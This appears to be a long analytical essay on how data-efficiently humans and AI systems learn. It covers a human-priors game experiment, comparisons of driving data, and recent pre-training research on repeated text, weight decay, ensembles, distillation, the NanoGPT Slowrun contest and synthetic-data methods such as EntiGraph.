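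Nobody knows whether one synapse corresponds to one parameter. In a 2021 study, Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of 5 to 8 layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single nerve cell, which suggests that the brain is equivalent to a network with many more parameters than the brain has synapses. But they didn't test how many nerve cells it would take to imitate an artificial network. Much of the cell's complicated behaviour may also be irrelevant to what it computes. Byrnes compares the cell to a transistor, which engineers describe with a 22-parameter physical model although it only has to switch on and off. Knoche uses one parameter per synapse as a cautious baseline and calls the real figure unclear.

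### What players bring to a new game

Adults already know a great deal when researchers measure how fast they learn. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tried to stop people from using that knowledge. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. They redrew the game so that familiar cues no longer helped, mostly without changing the rules or the shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 people online and told them only to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible.

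| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects look like something misleading, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 minutes |
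| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues about objects disappear at once | 20 minutes |

General expectations, such as that a distinct object is worth investigating, helped more than specific facts, such as what a key is for. Infants also acquire the general expectations earlier. They have a basic notion of objects by about two months, but don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months.

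To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, the researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent, which started without any such knowledge, on a smaller game of the same kind. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces the agent could use did not significantly affect its performance. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to an assumption about visual similarity built into its type of network.

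The experiment is good evidence that people learn new games quickly because they already know a lot, but weaker evidence that they would learn like machines without that knowledge. In the simplest game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent needed about 4 million, over 1,300 times as many. Removing the visual cues from the larger game slowed people by a factor of 11. At 3,000 presses a minute, 20 minutes of play is about 60,000 presses, still far fewer than the agent needed for an easier game.

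That comparison is rough, with some faults favouring people and others favouring the agent. The full game was too hard for the agent, so Dubey and colleagues couldn't compare people and machines on it. So many players gave up on the hardest version that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing, and the true average is probably longer than 20 minutes. The players who continued still knew how falling objects behave and what the arrow keys did. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they themselves struggled to finish the game, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The agent used a method from 2017, and newer methods need far less play.

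### Learning to drive

How much less data humans need than AI systems to learn to drive depends on what one counts as training. Patel says that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and that even if one counts the previous 16 years, the teenager has needed three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving cars.

A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Knoche reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised system. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total is 6.7 million hours, about 70 times the teenager's waking life, and Tesla's is 333 million hours, about 3,600 times. Patel's range fits Tesla's total but not Waymo's, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Distance driven is a loose measure of training data, since a firm may learn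 little from most of those miles.

Knoche thinks two things explain most of the gap. First, the teenager's lessons come after nearly two decades of learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Second, the driving model has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which makes the model over 4,000 times smaller than the brain by the one-to-one count. A model that small needs far more data to reach a given standard, if it can reach it at all. Knoche doesn't think a lack of simulated practice explains the gap, because both companies already train with learned simulators.

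Model size is a more convincing explanation of the gap with human learners for driving systems than for frontier language models, because scaling laws predict that enlarging a model reduces the data needed most when the model is very small for its training set. But this explanation depends on driving following a scaling law similar to the one for text, which Knoche assumes without demonstrating.

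Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's entire training data is unfair, but says people would still win a fair comparison. That comparison would give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He argues that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a human, because if one could, somebody would already have taken this much easier route.

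In reply, Knoche gives about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. EfficientZero V2 is a game-playing system that plans with a learned model of its environment, and the larger version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, which is less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life but hundreds of times the teenager's practice at the wheel. Knoche concedes that researchers still lack some ideas, especially about how a system could learn a model of the world that transfers to new tasks.

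That concession supports much of what Byrnes claims. A car's limited memory can't explain why nobody has shown such a learner in a data centre, where the driving could be simulated and the model could be as large as the budget allowed. But the lack of a demonstration doesn't prove that the missing idea is big. The experiment would be expensive, and companies that want to sell rides have had little reason to run it.

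### What the human example proves

People show that a physical system can become generally competent from a few hundred million words, together with a lifetime of other experience and whatever the genome supplies. This supports Gu's argument that such efficiency is possible. It doesn't show that a system could manage with the words alone. It also doesn't show that one change to today's training methods would be enough, since the human advantage might come from several smaller advantages combined.

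The brain's learning algorithm is still unknown. Knoche thinks it almost certainly isn't backpropagation, the method artificial networks use to work out how to change each weight. But according to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, every biologically plausible learning rule proposed since 1949 has performed worse than backpropagation or about the same. Either researchers haven't found the right rule, or people's efficiency comes from something else, such as what they try to predict, what they find rewarding or how they choose their experience.

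The amount of computation required is equally uncertain, because a learner can get by with less data if it does more computation on each example. AlphaZero, a system that learned chess and Go, played 40 million games against itself. Byrnes imagines someone objecting that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest in its head. Counting only real games would then make AlphaZero look very efficient, but it would have practiced just as much. If the brain replays and imagines experience on that scale, it does a lot of computation even though it takes in little data. Byrnes doubts that it does, because people replaying a memory are mostly not attending to anything new, so replay replaces new experience instead of adding to it. Knoche expects most methods that close the gap to need more computation than frontier models use now, while Byrnes thinks the brain's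 own computation is modest, so their forecasts differ. Counting the words people take in can't settle this, because it doesn't measure how much computation the brain does on each word.

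## Pre-training experiments with a fixed amount of text

Comparisons with people don't identify a better learning algorithm, so researchers have looked for one by trying to minimize validation loss on a small corpus, using as much compute as they like. Since September 2025, they have reported data-efficiency factors of 5 to 13 on corpora of 100 million to 200 million tokens.

### Reading the same text again

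The simplest way to get more out of a corpus is to train on it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that repeated text was nearly as useful as fresh text for up to about four epochs, after which each pass added less. In *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a model with 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of web text ended with a loss of 3.802 when trained for one epoch and 3.365 when trained for four.

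Later work has kept the rule of thumb about four epochs but rejected the formula that came with it. According to the formula, every additional pass lowers the loss at least slightly, but Kim and colleagues found that the loss eventually rises. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen the loss rise in some runs, but left most of them out when they fitted the formula.

The loss rises because of overfitting. A model that reads the same text many times starts to memorise details specific to that text, so its predictions of the training text keep improving while its predictions of new text get worse. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found that this worsening began at roughly 9 to 14 epochs for corpora of 10 million to 100 million tokens. It began in fewer epochs for larger models, which makes it harder to compensate for scarce text by using a bigger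 model.

### Stronger regularisation

Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed set of 200 million tokens of web text. In what they call the standard recipe, they tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights, and left the other settings at their usual values. A tenfold increase in parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75.

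The remedy was weight decay, an old technique that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. A weight then stays large only if training on the text keeps pushing it away from zero. It is a form of regularisation, the general name for safeguards against overfitting. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, a default taken from GPT-3, but the two larger models did best at 3.2, about 30 times as much. With the right setting for each size, every increase in size lowered the loss.

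Heavy weight decay wasn't already standard partly because developers with plenty of fresh text have less need for it. It also makes the loss fall more slowly than usual for most of the run and then drop quickly near the end, so anyone who compared the runs halfway through would have chosen the wrong one. The best value depends on the size of the model. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's best setting for larger models, bigger models were no longer reliably better. The researchers had to repeat the search for every combination of model size and corpus, which would be extremely expensive with frontier models.

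The original 1.4-billion-parameter model had only 16 layers, fewer than the 600-million-parameter one, so its poor result under the standard recipe might have come from its odd proportions. Kim and colleagues later trained better-proportioned models with 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, and these also overfitted without strong weight decay.

### Estimating a loss that nobody has reached

Since the loss now fell steadily with size, Kim and colleagues could ask how low it would go with an unlimited number of parameters. They fitted a curve to their four models, with $N$ in billions of parameters:

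$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches an asymptote of 3.43. Nobody can train an infinitely large model, so the asymptote is always an extrapolation, and its accuracy depends on whether larger models continue to follow the curve.

The curve's almost perfect fit to the four points is weak evidence, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit most sets of four points quite well. The two additional models are a better test, and the curve predicted their losses with errors of 0.005 and 0.008. According to the curve, increasing model size beyond 3.2 billion parameters can lower the loss by only about 0.015, so an error of 0.008 is about half of the remaining gain. But the loss of a 300-million-parameter model also varied by about 0.008 when the researchers repeated its training with different random choices.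 Refitting the curve on repeated runs moved the asymptote by at most 0.02.

For single models, most of the benefit of strong regularisation doesn't depend on the extrapolation. The curve puts the 1.4-billion-parameter model less than 0.04 above the asymptote. That model has a measured data-efficiency factor of 2.09, compared with 2.29 for the hypothetical infinite model.

### Averaging several models

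An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues trained the members on the same 200 million tokens but started them from different random weights and showed them the text in different orders. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43, the estimated minimum for a single model of any size. As the number of members grew, the loss approached 3.34.

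The settings that make the best single model don't make the best ensemble. When each member trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, it overfitted slightly, but the estimated limit for the ensemble fell from 3.34 to 3.27. Large ensembles of large members gave an estimate of 3.17.

Estimating this last figure, 3.17, takes one extrapolation for the number of members and another for their size, and converting it into the factor of 5.17 takes a third fitted curve. An error of 0.02 in the figure would change the factor by only about 7 percent, but the researchers didn't test how errors add up when one fit depends on another. They advise treating the asymptotes as rough estimates. The factor of 3.75 for five real models with 1.4 billion parameters each is more reliable.

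The members of an ensemble have to be trained separately. In an early experiment, training ten networks jointly as if they were one improved the loss by only 0.02 over a single network. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, reached a loss of 3.577, barely better than an ordinary model's 3.587. Averaging the members' weights instead of their predictions produced a model that performed close to chance on the benchmarks. One theory, by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that text usually contains several clues to the right answer, and that a single network tends to rely on one of them while separately trained networks rely on different ones.

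### Why averaging delays overfitting

Yang and colleagues explain mathematically why ensembles can profit from more passes over the same text. They write the expected test error of $K$ averaged models as

$$L_K = C_{\text{cross}} + \frac{C_{\text{self}} - C_{\text{cross}}}{K}$$

where $C_{\text{self}}$ is the average squared error of one model and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is the average product of two models' errors on the same input. If all the models make the same mistakes, the two quantities are equal and averaging achieves nothing. Suppose instead that $C_{\text{self}}$ is 0.5 and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.3. Four models then have an error of 0.35, and no number of models can get below 0.3.

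In their analysis, $C_{\text{self}}$ keeps growing late in training in proportion to the square root of training time, while $C_{\text{cross}}$ stays bounded. The late damage therefore comes from models diverging from one another, and averaging divides it by $K$. In most cases they studied, a larger ensemble should train for longer. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that ensemble members should train on the text twice as many times as a single model.

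The analysis covers a much simpler learner than a language model. The learner trains only one layer of weights, has as many parameters as training examples, and learns from answers that contain no noise. The error stops growing when the number of parameters differs from the number of examples. The experiments with language models are still consistent with the analysis. An ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model of twice the width, with the same training computation.

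The formula also implies a limit to what averaging can achieve, because part of $C_{\text{cross}}$ comes from gaps and chance patterns in the text that all the members have read. Averaging more members does not remove that part. To improve further, a developer needs more text or a learner that makes better use of the same text.

### Getting the gain into one model

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computing per token as running one. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues used distillation. They generated new text with the members of an eight-model ensemble, then trained one 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the student's size. The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of the size.

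The student was trained on the real text 16 times, with nine generated tokens for every real one. This made 33.4 billion training tokens in total, 160 times as many as in a single pass over the corpus. The method reduces the data needed and the compute used to run the model, but it requires far more compute for training.

The method worked even when the teacher was no bigger or better than the student. A 300-million-parameter teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student of the same size with a loss of 3.44. When the student trained on the teacher's text without the original corpus, its loss was 4.07. The teacher can't add facts that weren't in the corpus. Kim and colleagues suggest, again following Allen-Zhu and Li, that the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself from a new initialization, much as an ensemble of two models would.

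### Adding mathematics to a trained model

The abstract of the preprint by Kim and colleagues gives the factor of 17.5 for adding mathematics to a trained model, but the conference version moves it to an appendix. The average scores on three mathematics benchmarks show where the improvement came from.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| None beyond its original pre-training | 24.3 |
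| 4 billion tokens, usual settings | 30.6 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| The same, repeated for four epochs | 35.8 |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, usual settings | 39.2 |

A batch is the set of examples that the algorithm processes before each adjustment to the weights. Smaller batches raised the score by almost 4 points without using more data, but the run on 73 billion tokens didn't get this improvement because the researchers retuned only its learning rate. With smaller batches, that run might have scored higher, which would have lowered the factor. Most of the ensemble's 1.4-point margin came from one benchmark of school-level word problems.

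Because all eight models started from the same trained model rather than from scratch, the researchers could average their weights into a single model. It scored 41.3 percent and took no more compute to run than one of the eight. This makes the approach practical for teaching an existing model a subject for which little text is available.

### NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest to reach the lowest validation loss by training on 100 million tokens of web text. Several tracks have time limits, and one, the unlimited track, has almost none. The records on the unlimited track show how much computing each improvement took, measured in hours on one H100, a data-centre chip.

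| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One 2.7-billion-parameter model with strong regularisation | 3.402 | 6 |
| 27 February | Average of eight such models | 3.264 | 54 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 128 |
| 19 March | Larger models that run some layers several times | 3.045 | about 700 |
| 23 April | More models and several changes to their design | 3.001 | about 2,200 |

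On 19 March, Q Labs announced a data-efficiency factor of 10, up from 2.4 at the start. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched the performance that a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach.

The first entry cost about $12. At the same hourly price, the April record cost about $4,200, and it used roughly 30,000 times the computing of a single ordinary pass over the text. Ordinary training on 12 times as much text would take 12 times the computing of that single pass, or 144 times if the model grew in proportion. So the contestants used at least 200 times as much computing as they would have needed with more text.

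Some of the progress came without extra compute. On the track with a limit of one hour on eight chips, participants reduced the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months. If the loss depends on the amount of text in the way that Kim and colleagues measured, this is equivalent to having a little under twice as much text. Participants reshuffled the text for each epoch, altered how the network passes information between its layers, and averaged the weights from late in training. No single change lowered the loss by more than 0.027, so the progress looks more like the gradual refinement of a known method than the discovery of a new one.

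Some of the small steps may be luck, since several improved the record by 0.006 or less and Kim and colleagues measured random variation of about 0.008. Contestants also compete on the same validation text, so over many entries they could end up choosing changes that happen to suit it. The organisers said on Hacker News that this was hard for now because each entry extracts so little information, and that they would eventually switch to other text.

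### A population of models from a few runs

Mandal and colleagues, most of whom work at Q Labs, have since reached a loss of 2.987. Training every member of an ensemble from scratch wastes much of the effort, so they collect many models from each run. Each two-epoch training cycle starts with a high learning rate, which pushes the model away from its previous solution. The learning rate then falls while the weight decay rises, the model settles into a new solution, and the researchers save a copy.

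After the first few cycles, each copy also learns to match the predictions of the copy before it. This helps because the corpus shows only the word that came next, while the earlier copy gives a probability for every word that could have. If a sentence continues with "sofa", the earlier copy may also give "couch" a high probability. A short calculation on separate text then sets each copy's weight in the average. The weights often favor copies that are mediocre on their own but right where the others are wrong.

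Eight models trained separately for 32 epochs each reached a loss of 3.048. The new method reached 3.003 with the same total of 256 epochs, and it needed only about 56 epochs to match the older method. Without the step in which copies learn from their predecessors, the loss was 3.028, so that step accounts for more than half of the advantage. The best result, a loss of 2.987, took 960 epochs and produced 480 copies. Mandal and colleagues put its data-efficiency factor at 12.9. The loss was only 0.016 lower than with 256 epochs, despite nearly four times as much training, so this approach too seems to be running into a limit.

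Averaging models is useful only after repeating the text has given most of its benefit. With a budget of four epochs, one model trained on the text four times reached a loss of 3.365, while averaging four models trained on it once each gave 3.687. Mandal and colleagues recommend a single run for budgets of up to about 128 epochs, and found little benefit from more than three runs at any budget.

The best version of the 256-epoch ensemble takes a lot of compute to run. It combines 128 models, all trained on 100 million tokens, and uses about 230 billion parameters to process each token. An ensemble of 16 models is almost as good. Distilling the ensemble into one model should be possible, since Kim and colleagues did so with a smaller ensemble, but Mandal and colleagues didn't try it.

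The researchers also report a factor of 16 based on accuracy on three simple benchmarks, where the average rose from 64.4 percent for the eight separate models to 66.0 percent. This factor is less reliable than the 12.9. The standard error on each benchmark is at least 1 percentage point, and the 256-epoch version scored 65.7 percent, which they convert into a factor of 14.2. On one of the three benchmarks, the longer training lowered accuracy.

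### The baseline behind the factor

The factors of 12.9 and 5.17 aren't directly comparable because they are measured against different baselines. Kim and colleagues compare their methods with a standard recipe that already repeats the text, and they tune the number of repetitions. The Slowrun figures are relative to nanochat, a public training program whose reference model is trained on the text only once. If four epochs are nearly as good as four times as much fresh text, a contestant could get a factor of almost 4 over that baseline without any new technique.

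The losses reported by Mandal and colleagues allow a rough check. Training their own model for four epochs instead of one reduced its loss from 3.802 to 3.365. Under the data exponents that Kim and colleagues measured, that reduction is equivalent to using about 3 times as much data. Dividing 12.9 by 3 gives about 4, close to what Kim and colleagues got from real ensembles. The check assumes that loss depends on data the same way in two different corpora, so it shows only that the two sets of results are compatible.

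Early in the contest, a reader of Hacker News' *NanoGPT Slowrun* thread asked why the organisers had picked a baseline designed for speed. The answer was that the fast version also needs much less data than the original NanoGPT. This is a fair defence of the choice, but a model designed for a single quick pass is still easy to beat when compute is unlimited.

### Other ways to learn from repeated text

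Another approach is to change the prediction task each time the model sees a text. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens that the training program has hidden. The program hides different tokens on each pass, so the same sentence gives the model a new task each time, whereas a model that predicts the next token repeats the same task. The diffusion model should therefore overfit more slowly.

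Kim and colleagues list diffusion among the methods that recent studies found useful when data is scarce, citing 2025 work by Prabhudesai and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues. They object that none of these studies used regularisation strong enough for training repeatedly on the same text. Almost any method that reduces overfitting will look good compared with an ordinary model that is overfitting badly. To show that diffusion itself is more data-efficient, researchers would have to compare it with an ordinary model trained with the right weight decay, and preferably compare ensembles too.

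Data augmentation, which alters the training examples slightly, has the same purpose. It worked well on the small text collections of earlier decades, as did ensembles and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Slowrun offers some evidence that mild versions of augmentation help. Reshuffling the text for every epoch lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.376. Later, shuffling whole documents lowered the loss by a further 0.007 on the one-hour track and 0.013 on the 15-minute track. These gains are modest, but they require no extra resources. Stronger augmentation, such as having a model rephrase the corpus, adds information that the model learned from other text, so the amount of data is no longer really fixed.

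Many entrants in the BabyLM Challenge tried to imitate how children learn by using a curriculum, which starts with easy text and moves on to harder text. Warstadt and colleagues found that these attempts were mostly unsuccessful. Better network designs improved results more, and some teams also did well with distillation. In both contests, general improvements to training have worked better than ideas taken from child development.

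### From 100 million tokens to trillions

The corpora in these experiments are tiny. Slowrun uses one part in 185,000 of FineWeb, which holds 18.5 trillion tokens according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). Kim and colleagues repeated their measurements on up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated a factor of at least 5 at each of four corpus sizes. That is encouraging, but the sizes span only an eightfold range.

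They also give a reason to expect the factor to persist. Suppose the excess loss above some floor is $A_1/D^{\alpha}$ for the standard recipe and $A_2/D^{\alpha}$ for the better one. The standard recipe then matches the better one when it has $D'$ tokens, where

$$\frac{D'}{D} = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The corpus size does not appear on the right-hand side, so the factor is the same for any corpus size. This is true only if both recipes have the same exponent and floor. The fitted exponents are between 0.23 and 0.24 and the fitted floors between 1.89 and 1.96, which seems close enough.

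At 200 million tokens, the losses of the two recipes differ by 0.58. If the formula holds, the difference would shrink to about 0.05 at the frontier scale of 10 trillion tokens. That is less than the 0.07 spread between the fitted floors, so the data are consistent with both a fivefold advantage at that scale and no advantage. Kim and colleagues call this part of their analysis preliminary.

Even if the largest factor carried over in full, it would close only a small part of the gap with people. It would shrink a training set of 20 trillion tokens to about 1.6 trillion, still about 8,000 times the 200 million that Patel attributes to a person.

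Lower loss has also brought only simple skills so far. When Kim and colleagues extended their tests from three benchmarks to seven, the best ensemble averaged 47.5 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the best standard model. Much of the gain came from easy science questions and from predicting the last word of a passage. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, every model scored between 49 and 53 percent, where guessing would give 50. On the harder set of science questions, none reached the 25 percent expected from guessing. Tests on models this weak can't show whether a data-efficient method preserves the abilities that developers want, such as programming or long chains of reasoning.

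The cost of computing is the biggest obstacle to using these methods on a whole frontier corpus. The $4,200 ensemble achieved roughly what another 1.1 billion tokens would have, so each million tokens saved cost about $4. But its models are very large for their data, with about 18 parameters per token. If a developer kept that ratio and the same number of passes, ten times as much text would require ten times as many parameters, and training would cost 100 times as much. Training on 10 trillion tokens would cost about $42 trillion. A frontier developer would have to use far smaller models relative to the data, but strong regularisation and ensembles have the greatest advantage when models are large.

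Commercial developers have mostly done the opposite. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that developers routinely train small models on 10 to 400 times the compute-optimal amount of text, and that laboratories with spare computing can generate more text. Distillation partly addresses the first point, since the final model can be small even if its teacher models were large. The second point depends on whether generated text is as useful as real text.

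The same commenter thought it made sense to use every available trick on data that is expensive to obtain, and the arithmetic supports this. For a specialised corpus of a billion tokens, the bill by the same calculation is about $420,000, or around $40 for each million tokens saved. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which no developer could hire doctors or engineers to write for $40.

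## Experiments that turn a little real data into more practice

A developer can use computing power to make new training material from a little real data, instead of training more models on the same text. A language model can write documents related to those in its corpus, and a game-playing system can practise in its own simulation of a game it has played for only a few hours.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) draw on work by Finzi and colleagues to argue that a learner with limited computing power can benefit from material that a simple process generates. Students likewise learn from doing textbook exercises, even when every fact in them is already in the chapter. In classical information theory, processing data never adds information to it, but that result assumes a learner with unlimited computing power, which would already have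 worked out everything the data imply.

### Writing related documents

Ordinary pre-training treats each document as a separate sample and ignores connections between documents, such as that between a scientific paper and a program that implements it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, tried to exploit these connections. (This team, from Apple and Stanford, is not the one that analysed why ensembles delay overfitting.) Their method has three steps:

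1. Pre-train a model on the real text, and use a second, small model to find pairs of documents on similar subjects.
2. Train the first model further, so that it writes one document of a pair when it gets the other. A document can have several partners, which encourages varied output.
3. Give this generator real documents picked at random and collect what it writes. Then train a new model from scratch on the real and generated text together.

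The generator gets no instructions about what to keep. From a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, it produced an essay on espresso machines and an article comparing the city's coffee with New York's. The article praised the baristas at a café whose espresso the original poster had criticised.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the generator learns to infer the concept behind a document. If two documents $d_1$ and $d_2$ share a concept $c$, then

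$$P(d_2 \mid d_1) = \int P(d_2 \mid c)\,P(c \mid d_1)\,dc$$

To write a plausible partner for $d_1$, the generator has to infer which concepts $d_1$ could be about, which ordinary pre-training doesn't directly train a model to do. A model trained on the generated text then learns what the generator has learned, as in distillation.

The experiments tested the method on models with 3 billion parameters. One comparison model trained on the real text repeated 20 times, and another trained on much more real text. All the models in a run trained on the same total number of tokens.

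| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 10 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Generated text | 75 billion tokens | 125 billion tokens |
| Total training, including repeats | 200 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
| Average accuracy with repeated text | 47.66 percent | 55.35 percent |
| Gain from generated text | 2.32 points | 0.84 points |
| Gain from much more real text | 5.54 points | 1.73 points |
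| Generated documents with factual errors | 15.1 percent | 8.7 percent |

Generated text therefore improved the model 42 percent as much as extra real text did in the smaller run and 48 percent as much in the larger one. The model given extra real text had 20 times as much real text in the smaller run, but only about 10 times as much in the larger run, because the researchers ran out of unique documents and used 482 billion tokens about twice.

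These percentages can be roughly converted into data-efficiency factors, because benchmark accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. If that holds here, 42 percent of the gain from 20 times as much text equals the gain from $20^{0.42}$, or about 3.5, times as much text. The true figure may be nearer 2. Four passes over a text are almost as good as four times as much fresh text, so a model with 50 billion unique tokens would already get most of the benefit of 200 billion. Twenty times as much text, or 1 trillion tokens, would then be only about 5 times as much in effect, and $5^{0.42}$ is about 2.

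The comparison also favours the method in two ways. The token budget leaves out the computing used to train the generator and write 75 billion tokens with it. The researchers also used the same training settings throughout, but Kim and colleagues found that models need much stronger weight decay when trained on repeated text, so a baseline with settings chosen for 20 passes might have done better. Doubling the size of the baseline model raised its accuracy by 2.69 points, slightly more than the generated text did, though it roughly doubled the computing per token.

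The larger run gives mixed evidence about scale. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is lower when a model predicts text better. On held-out web text, generated documents gave about half of the available improvement in perplexity in the smaller run but only a sixth in the larger one. But the documents themselves were better in the larger run. A language model acting as judge found factual errors in 8.7 percent of them, down from 15.1 percent in the smaller run. It found errors in 1.8 percent of real documents. The share of generated documents unrelated to their source fell from 25.6 to 7.8 percent.

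Most developers who generate training text use a stronger model as the teacher. Yang and colleagues cite a report that such text can be seven times as effective as real text, but they also cite evidence that the student soon stops improving as it approaches the teacher's level. Their own generator learned only from the corpus, except that the documents were matched by a small model that other developers had trained on other data.

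They attribute the need for generated text to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A". A design without this weakness might learn the connections between documents from the originals, so generated text would add little.

### Rewriting a specialist corpus

Companies and professions often have far less text than a pre-training corpus contains. In his doctoral thesis, *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang (2026) asks how a trained model could learn from about a million tokens. He took 265 articles and stories, 1.3 million tokens in all, and expanded them with a method called EntiGraph. In EntiGraph, a language model lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes about how they relate. Using GPT-4-Turbo, a strong model at the time, he produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for each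 original token.

After training on EntiGraph's text, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model correctly answered 56.22 percent of multiple-choice questions about the documents without access to them, up from 39.49 percent. Training on the original documents alone did not help, and accuracy rose much more slowly with training on paraphrases. The paraphrases used almost as much new wording as EntiGraph's text, so EntiGraph's advantage probably came from spelling out relations.

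Suppose one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C. A model that trains on both may still fail to connect A with C, and EntiGraph writes that connection down. Yang analyses a simplified version in which each entity has $\lambda$ recorded relations on average and the model memorises only what it reads. As the generator writes more, the share of all pairs that the model knows approaches

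$$(1-\rho)^2, \quad \text{where } \rho = e^{\lambda(\rho-1)}$$

and $\rho$ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. With two relations per entity, $\rho$ is about 0.20 and the limit is about 63 percent. The other pairs stay out of reach because no chain in the documents joins them. Real models know more than the documents contain, but the analysis explains why extra rewriting eventually stops helping.

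To test whether the smaller model had simply learned from GPT-4-Turbo's own knowledge, Yang repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of about the same ability as the one in training. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4-Turbo, but it rose at the same rate as more text was added and showed no sign of levelling off at 334 million tokens. The method also raised accuracy from 48.26 to 53.87 percent on 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses, which totalled only 124,000 tokens.

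Errors were rarer in EntiGraph's text than in the text from synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, probably because EntiGraph's generator was given the source document. Yang and his co-workers checked 150 sentences by hand. About half were subjective, and the source documents supported 94 percent of the rest. Yang warns that a generator may invent more from a difficult research paper than from these fairly simple articles.

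EntiGraph reduces the amount of specialist text that a trained model needs, but not the trillions of tokens used to train that model and the generator. The original Llama 3 8B scored 60.35 percent on the questions when a search system put relevant passages into the prompt, which was higher than the score of the model that had learned the documents. Using both methods gave 62.60 percent.

Forethought adds that generated text is often less effective than human text, and that models usually do better when trained on a mixture of the two than on generated text alone. This agrees with the experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a student did much worse without the original corpus.

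### Training on patterns before language

Lee and colleagues used cellular automata to generate data that contains no words, then used that data in a stage before pre-training, called pre-pre-training. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that updates in steps, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state according to the cells around it.

The researchers used a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each with ten possible states, and a small neural network with random weights as the rule for producing the next grid. Every sequence had a different rule, so a model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from earlier ones. The researchers discarded sequences as too predictable if a standard compression program could shrink them to half their size or less. They turned the rest into tokens, trained a model on 164 million of them, and then trained it on text in the usual way. Between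 the two stages, they replaced the model's output layer and its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token.

In the main tests, the model's final perplexity was 4 to 6 percent lower than that of a model trained only on text, a reduction in loss of 0.04 to 0.06. It reached the text-only model's final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, measured in tokens, including those from the automata. On educational web text, the advantage was larger for a 3-billion-parameter model than for one about half its size. Gains on some reasoning tests were smaller. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

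More surprisingly, training on the 164 million tokens of automata worked better than training on 1.6 billion tokens of real text in the same early stage. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model starting on text first learns superficial patterns, while training on automata makes it practise inferring rules from context. Most of the benefit disappeared when they reset the attention layers, which relate tokens at different positions. After training on automata, the network also had 22 times as many attention units that match repeated patterns as a randomly initialised network.

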